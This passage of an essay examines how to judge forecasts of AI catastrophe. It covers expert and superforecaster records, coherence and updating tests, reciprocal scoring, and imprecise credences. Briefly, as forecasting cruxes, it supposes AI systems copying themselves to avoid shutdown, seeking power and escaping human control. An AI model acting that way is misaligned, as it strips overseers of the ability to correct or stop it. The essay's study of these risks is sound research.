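| Time span | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had begun by 2022, so the experts got better scores on the two shorter time spans. Their lead does not help anyone estimate the risk over a century, because both groups gave almost the same answer for that span. The lead also depended on what happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had begun before 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

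The agreement about the century may be partly coincidental. If the risk per year stayed constant, the experts' 11 percent over 25 years would become 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37 percent, over 100 years, close to the 40 they gave. The others' 18 percent would become 55 percent, well above their 42. They may have expected the danger to decline, or they may have failed to add up the risk over time. Tetlock and colleagues found that error in many of the forecasts about weapons and borders, and found least of it among the proliferation experts. Such checks give a listener some reason to prefer one long-range forecaster to another, but they show only that a forecaster's numbers are consistent with one another.

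### Experts and superforecasters on AI

XPT participants forecast the risk from AI directly. According to *Normal Tech*, the median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3 percent, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. The medians differ by 2.1 in log-odds, close to the difference of 2.4 between Ruth and Martin.

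From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute took the 169 participants through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. But the institute reports in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few changed their minds. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so their estimates for AI may partly reflect a general outlook on danger.

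In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 tournament questions that had answers and found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. This early result weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the experts' 3 percent, which is that superforecasters have better records. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and all of them did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not beat extending the trend either.

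On AI, the experts did better. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
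| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each outcome favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. On climate technology, the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

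Both groups therefore underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology, another sign that bias varies between subjects. A whole community can also share a bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. If Ruth and Martin share a bias, averaging their forecasts will not remove it.

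The experts' better forecasts of AI progress are a weak reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk. Faster progress may bring dangerous systems sooner, which leaves more of the century for something to go wrong. But a mathematics benchmark does not measure whether people will lose control of such systems. Someone could have predicted all four results perfectly and still put the risk of extinction far too high or far too low.

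### No correlation in 38 questions

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But the test could easily have missed a real connection, so these results don't show that forecasting skill is unrelated to judging long-term risk.

Scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. Suppose the correlation between true skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and lasting differences in skill account for only a quarter of the variation in scores. The expected correlation between scores and estimates is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. Even with all 169 participants, a standard significance test would detect a correlation of that size only about half the time. The participants were also very similar in accuracy, which makes any connection between accuracy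 and risk estimates harder to detect.

The questions were also poorly suited to separating people who disagree about AI. According to the tournament's summary, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators. Like Ruth and Martin, they could have equally good records and still disagree widely about catastrophe.

A clear correlation would also have been hard to interpret. Many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and a person who habitually gives low probabilities scores well on those. The same habit leads to low estimates of extinction risk. If accurate forecasters had worried less about AI, the reason could have been this habit rather than insight into AI.

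The scoring does undermine the argument that superforecasters deserve more trust about AI because they are more accurate, since on these questions they were no more accurate than the experts. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

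Nobody can yet build up a forecasting record on AGI itself, but more questions about AI would help in the meantime. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, though it treats extending such records to long-range questions as an unsolved problem.

The Forecasting Research Institute already runs something similar, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel, known as LEAP, answers monthly surveys about AI. *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. By June 2026, the institute had asked the panel a question from the first survey again, so it can see how the forecasts change, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. Once enough outcomes are known, the panel could reveal biases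 about AI that would not show up in a record of election forecasts. There will still be a gap between forecasts a few years ahead and forecasts for the rest of the century.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now produce much longer forecasting records than people can, and the best of them forecast about as well as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test with new questions. In October 2025, it reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best language model had an average Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters did better, at 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

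Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* report a similar result from early 2026. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 1.25 points on 99 questions. On yes-or-no questions, a lead of that size means giving the actual outcome a probability about 1.3 percent higher, in relative terms. The difference was not statistically significant. A year earlier, the lead was 20 points, or about 22 percent.

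Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as those forecasts age. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The best systems may be slightly ahead of the superforecasters or slightly behind, but they are good enough for their records to be worth studying.

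An AI system can answer thousands of questions on hundreds of subjects. It could quickly make enough 1 percent forecasts to test them, though someone would still have to write suitable questions and wait for the outcomes. A tester can also keep the system and its instructions unchanged, which ensures that the forecaster answering the question about AI is the one with the record. With enough subjects, the tester could measure how much the system's bias varies between them, which nobody can do for Ruth.

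The number of subjects still matters more than the number of questions. ForecastBench generates many of its questions automatically from five sources, including economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. If each source counts as one subject, a report of 10 percent would have a range of 3.6 to 25 percent even with 10,000 questions from all five, which is no better than with 100 questions spread over ten subjects.

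Even an unchanged system does not always use the same process. Another part of ForecastBench takes questions from prediction markets and similar sites, and gives the systems the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none beat those prices after correcting for the number of tests. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. A system can earn an excellent record by staying close to a good price. There is no price with a comparable record for an AI catastrophe by 2100, so the system would have to forecast in some other way that its record does not test.

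Asking thousands of questions also does not shorten the wait to check forecasts about the end of the century. One way to avoid the wait is to train a system only on text from before 1990, then ask it thousands of 25-year questions whose answers people now know. Such tests are easy to get wrong, because later information can leak into the training text or the search results. Partly for this reason, Metaculus, in *AI forecasting in 2026*, distrusts claims that AI systems match superforecasters when those claims rest on questions already settled.

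A clean test of this kind would be the best evidence yet on whether calibration holds over decades. It would include wars, inventions and financial crises, but no case in which people built machines more capable than themselves. The listener would still have to decide whether a bias measured on those subjects is good evidence of a bias in forecasts about such machines.

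## Testing a long-range credence before the outcome is known

A listener who doubts that Ruth's record on elections carries over to AI can examine her 10 percent credence in an AI catastrophe. He can ask what else she believes, watch how her credence changes, give her questions that will be settled within a few years, and see how well she predicts other forecasters' answers. Each test can expose a fault, but she could pass all four and still be wrong about the catastrophe.

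### Do her other probabilities produce 10 percent?

Suppose Ruth thinks an AI catastrophe would take three steps:

- Developers build AI systems that outperform people at almost all work. She gives this 80 percent.
- If they do, people lose control of the systems. She gives this 25 percent.
- If people lose control, at least a tenth of humanity dies. She gives this 50 percent.

Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10, which matches her forecast. Her forecast could be higher than the product, because catastrophes can also happen in other ways, such as deliberate misuse, but it can't be lower. If she had said 50 percent for the loss of control, the product would be 20 percent, and she would have to change at least one of her four numbers, though she couldn't tell from the check which to change.

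The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a real chain of this kind, which Rose Hadshar quotes in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. He estimated a 65 percent chance that powerful AI systems that can plan will become feasible by 2070, and an 80 percent chance that there will be strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and a 65 percent chance that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. The product is about 14 percent. The chain would also be coherent if each of the four numbers were ten points lower, which would make the product 6 percent, or ten points higher, which would make it 25 percent.

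Martin's 1 percent can pass as well. He might agree with Ruth that the first step is 80 percent likely but give the others 5 and 25 percent, which makes the product 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.01. Comparing the chains at least shows where he and Ruth disagree.

The same check can show what a forecaster's stated probabilities imply about a question she hasn't answered. After the XPT, 78 superforecasters answered a survey about the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Their median was 1 percent, while their median unconditional probability of extinction from AI was 0.225 percent. A person who held both views would have to give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 0.225/1, or 22.5 percent. If she had said 50 percent elsewhere, her numbers would conflict. The check applies only to one person's answers, because the medians for two questions can come from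 different people. The survey question also covered extinction from any cause, not just AI, so even an individual's answers might not conflict.

### Does her number move too much?

A rational credence equals the average value its holder expects it to have later. If Ruth expects next year's evidence to bring her to 12 percent on average, she should say 12 percent now. Her credence can still be more likely to fall than to rise. If she thinks the danger is the same every year until 2100, each safe year lowers her credence by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. The small chance that the event happens and raises her credence to 100 percent balances those falls.

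Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 and 100. Let p be today's credence and q tomorrow's. Ruth doesn't know q yet, but its expected value, E[q], must equal p. The expected fall in her uncertainty is therefore

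p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p² = E[(q − p)²]

The last expression is her expected squared movement. This equals her expected reduction in uncertainty on each day, so the totals are equal over any number of days. Her uncertainty is zero once she learns the outcome, so if she starts at 10 percent, her expected total squared movement is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

If she says 10 percent until the day she learns the answer, her total movement equals her Brier score, which is 0.81 after a catastrophe and 0.01 after a safe century. At 10 percent, she expects a total of 0.09. If she instead swings between 10 and 20 percent as the news changes, each swing adds 0.01, so nine swings already add up to the total she expected. They also leave her at 20 percent, where she should expect another 0.16 of movement before she learns the answer.

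A total above 0.09 is only weak evidence against her, though, because the total varies widely. Ruth gives a catastrophe a 10 percent chance, and a single jump from there to certainty would add 0.81. Since movement is never negative, the average alone implies only that a total of 1.8 or more has a probability of at most 5 percent (0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09). Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to 1.64, which would still take 164 swings to reach.

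The listener can do better if he chooses the two numbers in advance. A credence of 10 percent has at most a one-in-two chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise its expected value would be above 10. From 20 percent, the chance of falling back to 10 is at most 8/9, by the same argument applied to her credence in a safe century, which would have to rise from 80 to 90. Nine swings consist of five rises and four falls, so their probability is at most (1/2)⁵ × (8/9)⁴, or about 2 percent. The swings are therefore good evidence that she is overreacting to news. The evidence is much weaker if he chose the numbers after noticing the pattern, since many other patterns would also have looked suspicious.

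Overreaction is common even among practised forecasters. Augenblick and Rabin examined 3,408 people from the Good Judgment Project, who forecast 291 world events, and found 20 percent more movement in their forecasts than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. The correlation was 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) presents experiments and market data in which people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Most news about a catastrophe decades away is weak evidence, so a credence about one is more likely to move too much than too little.

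Detecting that one person misweights evidence usually takes many questions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave new evidence 1.2 times its proper weight. The test detected the error in 10 percent of samples with ten questions each and in 62 percent of samples with 100. Ruth's AI catastrophe forecast covers only one question, and testing how she updates on her settled questions would again assume that her habits carry over to AI.

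Too little movement is even harder to detect. If Ruth lowers her number slightly after every safe year and the century ends safely, her total will be about 0.0001, even though she will have done nothing wrong. A man who got 10 percent from a dream and never reconsidered it would have a similar total. The test can also barely detect a bad starting point. In another simulation, people started at 60 percent when they should have started at 50, then updated correctly. Even with 100 questions, the test rejected them 6 percent of the time, barely more than the 5 percent expected for people who make no mistakes.

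### Questions that close sooner

Ruth and Martin could look for an event in the next few years that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a search in April and May 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The subject was existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Ruth and Martin are forecasting a much broader event.

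The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, yet their estimates hardly converged. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Several of those who changed their estimates attributed the change to events outside the study, such as politicians paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

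They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 percent.

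The groups' forecasts explain why the expected change is so small. The median concerned participant gave such a finding a 25 percent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. The finding would therefore favour the concerned group's forecast by 25 to 1, and the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. But that increase would narrow the gap between the groups by less than one percentage point, and the sceptics thought the finding very unlikely. They could not coherently have expected much more change because, by the argument about swings, someone whose credence is 0.12 percent can give at most a 12 percent chance to its ever reaching 1 percent.

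Most of the questions close in 2030, but events have in effect settled one of them. The median concerned participant gave a 10 percent chance to AI solving novel mathematical problems, and the median sceptic gave it 20 percent. AI systems have since solved famous open problems. This favours the sceptics' forecast by 2 to 1, but the question was a weak crux because neither group's forecast of catastrophe depended much on the answer. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was 0.12 percent if AI solved such problems and 0.10 percent if it didn't, and the concerned group's medians were 20 percent and 24 percent.

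The groups agreed more about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40 percent probability, and the sceptics 30 percent, to AI causing extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within a thousand years. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at most economically important thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives, and how fast, so questions that close by 2030 can provide little evidence about it.

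Cruxes still help hold people to what they said would change their credence. If a sceptic promises to raise her credence to 1 percent after a METR finding and then stays at 0.1 percent, she should have to explain what she had overlooked. The institute leaves open how much a group's good forecasts for 2030 should increase our trust in its estimate for 2100.

### Predicting other forecasters

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use other people's opinions more directly. They divide skilled forecasters into two teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. This method can score a forecast about 2100 before the outcome is known.

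The reward is meant to encourage honest work. If Ruth believes that the other team is competent and trying to find the truth, her best guess about its answer is her own best estimate. But people could coordinate on a lazy answer instead. In Karger and colleagues' example, three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could all say zero, all copy a figure of 100 million from a quick search, or all do careful work and arrive at 500 million. If everyone knows that one of them always does the careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too in order to win.

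Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, and another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third could win prizes only by lottery.

| Reward | Error of the central estimate | Error across the whole range of estimates |
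|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

These are standardised medians, and lower is better. On the main measure, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked as well as rewarding accuracy, and on the other it worked slightly worse. But the superforecasters on the panel were the most accurate group in the study, so anyone who predicted their forecasts well was also close to the truth. The experiment therefore shows that the reward makes people try harder, but not what happens when the panel is wrong.

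The institute used reciprocal scoring in the XPT for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. Hadshar compares the fifth of each group who predicted others best with the group as a whole:

| Median risk from AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters | All AI experts | Best-scoring AI experts |
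|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute found the same for catastrophes from every source. If people with this skill are also more accurate about the distant future, their lower estimates deserve more weight. But there were only five AI experts in the best-scoring group. Superforecasters also scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They may have scored better because they already knew one another's views.

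A more basic objection is that the method rewards shared mistakes. Suppose the evidence supports 10 percent, but everyone on the other team has made the same error and says 1 percent. Martin gets a perfect score for predicting 1 percent, while Ruth loses points if she assumes the other team reasons as well as she does. Karger and colleagues exclude this case from their mathematical model by assuming that each forecaster's information is right on average. They reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. For AI, that reply relies on the same inference from small questions to a large one that the listener was trying to avoid.

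Narayanan and Kapoor add in their Normal Tech essay that more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth, because there is so little evidence about AI risk. They also point out that the XPT's medians are now public, so people in a future tournament could start from those figures and adjust them slightly. Their forecasts might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. The institute plans to compare the XPT participants' accuracy on questions closing in 2024, 2030 and 2050. By the middle of the century, it should be possible to check whether the participants who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts in 2022 were also the most accurate about real events.

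## Ranges, and refusing to give a number

Even if Ruth's 10 percent passes all these tests, she may feel that it is more exact than her evidence allows. She could instead say that the probability of an AI catastrophe is from 1 to 20 percent, which covers both her old number and Martin's, or she could decline to give a number.

### What an imprecise credence is

If Ruth thinks some numbers in her range are more likely than others to be the true risk, she can take a weighted average of the range to get an ordinary credence. Philosophers who defend imprecise credences instead represent a person's opinion by a set of credence functions, each of which gives every proposition a single probability. Ruth's set would contain a function for every number from 0.01 to 0.20, with no weights attached.

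Tang's *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences* borrows an example from Scott Sturgeon in which a person knows only that 80 to 90 percent of the well-mixed balls in a box are red. Sturgeon thinks she should be 80 to 90 percent confident of drawing a red ball, and no more exact than that. Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017) compares a fair coin with a mystery coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. Averaging evenly over the possible chances gives a credence of 0.5 in the mystery coin landing heads, the same as for the fair coin. Joyce objects that a person who settles on 0.5 acts as if she had reason to rule out the other chances. Roger White and Adam Elga deny that evidence ever calls for a range.

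The box and the mystery coin both have known limits. Nothing Ruth knows about AI rules out a risk of 0.5 percent or 30 percent the way knowledge of the box rules out 95 percent red. By switching to a range, she has to justify two numbers instead of one.

### Why the reliabilist theories don't extend to ranges

Tang accepts Sturgeon's verdict about the box and asks whether a reliabilist could explain it. The theories of justified credence that work for single numbers all have difficulty explaining it.

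One theory requires credences to match objective probabilities. If a box contains a definite share of red balls, perhaps 85 percent, the probability of drawing a red ball at random is a single number, so a credence of 80 to 90 percent that the ball will be red doesn't match it.

Calibration has a similar problem, because the share of propositions that turn out true is always a single number. A reliabilist could require only that the share fall inside the range, but that test is far too easy to pass. If a person gives a range of 40 to 60 percent to each of ten propositions and five are true, she passes. She would also have passed with 10 to 90 percent, and with 0 to 100 percent she could never fail.

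Tang's own theory compares a credence with the frequency of truth given its ground, which is also a single number. Physical chances don't supply ranges either. An atom's chance of decaying in the next minute may be exactly 0.5 even if a physicist knows only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Degrees of evidential support might come in ranges, but most reliabilists follow Goldman in trying to explain justification without them.

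### Scoring a range

That leaves accuracy, which requires a way of scoring ranges. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) extend the Brier score to ranges by scoring the more favourable end, which is the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Score after a catastrophe | Score after a safe century |
|---|---|---|
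| Ruth, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Martin, 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
| 1 to 20% | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| 18% | 0.6724 | 0.0324 |
| 0 to 100% | 0 | 0 |

Lower scores are better. The range of 1 to 20 percent beats Ruth whatever happens, and Martin can at best tie it. Someone who says 0 to 100 percent gets a perfect score without knowing anything. Seidenfeld and colleagues deal with this by faulting a set of forecasts only when a rival that is at least as precise does better.

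Another remedy is to add a penalty for width, but Tang argues that no size of penalty is right. If the penalty for a range of 1 to 20 percent is below about 0.032, the range scores better than a plain 18 percent whether or not the event happens. If the penalty is above that, 18 percent scores better either way. (Squaring the width gives a penalty of 0.036, so 18 percent wins.) At the threshold, they tie. People who defend ranges think that some evidence calls for a range and other evidence for a single number, but under this score either one of the two is better whatever the evidence, or they tie.

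Schoenfield proves that the problem is general. Her proof assumes that the measure of accuracy treats single numbers in the usual way, that it has a best and a worst value, and that no coherent opinion, precise or imprecise, is dominated by another. If a coin lands heads, the accuracy of a single credence in heads rises continuously from the worst value to the best as the credence goes from 0 to 1. So for any range of credences in heads, some single credence is equally accurate if the coin lands heads. That credence and the range must also be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, because otherwise one would dominate the other. Since every range has a single number that is exactly as accurate however the coin lands, a person who cares only about accuracy can never be required to adopt the range.

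Seidenfeld and colleagues had already proved that no single-number score is strictly proper for ranges. They offer a score with several parts, where each later part matters only if the earlier ones tie. It is strictly proper for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, such as choosing the option whose worst expected result is best.

Other philosophers give up other assumptions. Joyce would abandon the idea that a single number can measure accuracy, though Schoenfield argues that even then a credence of 0.5 is at least as accurate as any range centred on it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, would drop the requirement that a rational person expect her own credences to do strictly better than all others. Jason Konek allows some coherent opinions to be dominated, and lets the right range depend on how much a person minds error compared with missing the truth.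 His approach doesn't suit the box example, where the limits of 80 and 90 percent come from the evidence and not from anyone's attitude to error. Carr (2016), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, finds that only some measures of accuracy, combined with certain decision rules, favour ranges.

A reliabilist who accepts ranges may also have to choose between calibration and accuracy. For single numbers, Pettigrew showed that theories based on each pick out the same credences. But Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that the two aims can diverge for ranges, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) contains a parallel result.

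### When no fact settles the number

Tang's alternative keeps the range but changes what it means. On a reading Tang takes from Levinstein, if a person has a credence of 80 to 90 percent, there is no fact about which number in that range is her credence. She does not have a special kind of attitude that consists of a range. Levinstein thinks this reading escapes Schoenfield's argument.

Tang then proposes that an indeterminate credence is justified if the objective probability, given the person's ground, is indeterminate over the same range. The actual box has a definite share of red balls, but her ground is only that the share is between 80 and 90 percent. This ground excludes boxes with 95 percent red, but it doesn't determine whether the relevant cases are boxes with 80, 85 or 90 percent.

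The relevant cases can't be defined as those with the same share of red as the actual box, though one might object that they should be. Tang gives the example of a box that is either 85 or 20 percent red. Tom, who is 99 percent reliable, reports that it is 20 percent red. A credence of about 21 percent in red is then justified, even if Tom has made one of his rare mistakes and the real share is 85 percent.

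This is the most promising account of ranges for a reliabilist, but it would not give Ruth the range she wants, 1 to 20 percent. Counting AI as one more technology gave a probability of about 0.1 percent, and counting it as a more intelligent newcomer gave 67 percent. If her evidence doesn't favour either class, her credence should be indeterminate over something like 0.1 to 67 percent. To narrow that range, she needs reasons to exclude the classes at both ends, and they would have to be about as good as the reasons she needed, and lacked, for saying 10 percent.

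Ruth may also need a reason to change her answer. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily* that it is always irrational to move arbitrarily, without new evidence, from a precise credence to an imprecise one, but that moving the other way can be rational. If they are right, Ruth can't rationally retreat from 10 percent to a range just because someone has challenged her, though a person who began with the range could settle on 10 percent.

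She may eventually have to make a decision. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the risk is above 5 percent, and her range includes numbers on both sides of that. Whether or not she takes the precaution, she acts like someone whose credence is on one side of 5 percent. The same is true of a person who refuses to give any number.

### What rounding costs

People who refuse to give numbers often say that exact probabilities for political events are false precision. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a category and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. They used three sets of categories based on the language of US intelligence reports: seven for terms such as "unlikely"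 and "very likely", three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true.

| Median increase in Brier score | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

All of these losses except the 0.2 percent one are statistically significant. The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their scores were so good to begin with. A forecast of 2 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 16.7 percent, the middle of the lowest third, raises the score to 0.028. Even so, the forecasters' finer distinctions clearly carried information, and the sponsor had not chosen the questions to suit any formal model.

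The results for small probabilities are less encouraging. Ruth's 10 percent and Martin's 1 percent both fall in the lowest of the seven equal categories, so rounding would turn both into about 7 percent. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the forecasts in this category improved the median score by 0.5 percent under the Brier rule and 7.5 percent under the log rule, but it made superforecasters' scores worse by 32 and 55 percent respectively. Whether the difference between 1 and 10 percent means anything therefore depends on the forecaster.

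The study by Friedman and colleagues can't settle whether precision is valuable in forecasts about AI. They note that the average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, and that their data don't show the value of precision over many years. They could measure that value only because they had outcomes. If forecasters chose their numbers for an AI catastrophe almost at random, rounding would lose nothing of value, but nobody could find that out by scoring the forecasts. The study does refute the general claim that a subjective probability can't be meaningful to within a few percentage points.

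Friedman and colleagues treated each category as equivalent to its midpoint, which a defender of ranges would reject, so their study is also not a test of imprecise credences. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2017) offers some evidence on the other side. Its empirical results suggest that modelling credences as vague can help make a group's combined credences more accurate.

### Numbers in public policy

Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good.

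Numbers can also reveal disagreements that words would hide. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* how the CIA first told President Obama there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad. When Obama pressed for more detail, one official said 95 percent and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60. Asked to explain the gap, Morell said the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him warier of circumstantial evidence.

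Defenders of probabilities for AI catastrophe make the same case. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" is also making a forecast, but nobody can compare it with Ruth's or check it against the speaker's other opinions. Numbers allow such checks. MichaelDickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, points to a 2023 survey in which AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent. Their median was 10 percent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, though that is only one way it could happen. The two medians may come from different people, but the mismatch suggests that the wording affected the answers.

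These are good reasons for forecasters to publish numbers, but weaker reasons for a government to act on those numbers. In particular, forecasters can be held accountable mostly on questions that close soon, and nobody will be able to hold Ruth accountable in 2101.

In their Normal Tech essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as research and as a possible help to companies, but object when governments use them to justify coercion, such as restricting the open release of AI models. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the people their policy affects. They could do this for an asteroid impact, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones.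 For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable record and no theory to support an estimate, so an official could only repeat the forecaster's guess.

This argument makes one claim about reliability and another about political legitimacy, and either could be true without the other. Suppose an AI system had an excellent record on thousands of 25-year questions but could not explain its forecasts. Its estimate of 10 percent might be reliable, but a company facing restrictions could still fairly demand a reason it could examine. A legislature might also openly debate and adopt a method of estimating risk that later proves badly calibrated, in which case its decision would be legitimate even though the estimate was unreliable.

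Doubts about reliability also apply to arguments both for and against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgment about an unprecedented event. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that such policies should also do good if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the value of freedom to argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, and no evidence about calibration could establish or refute that argument.

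### The probability and the confidence behind it

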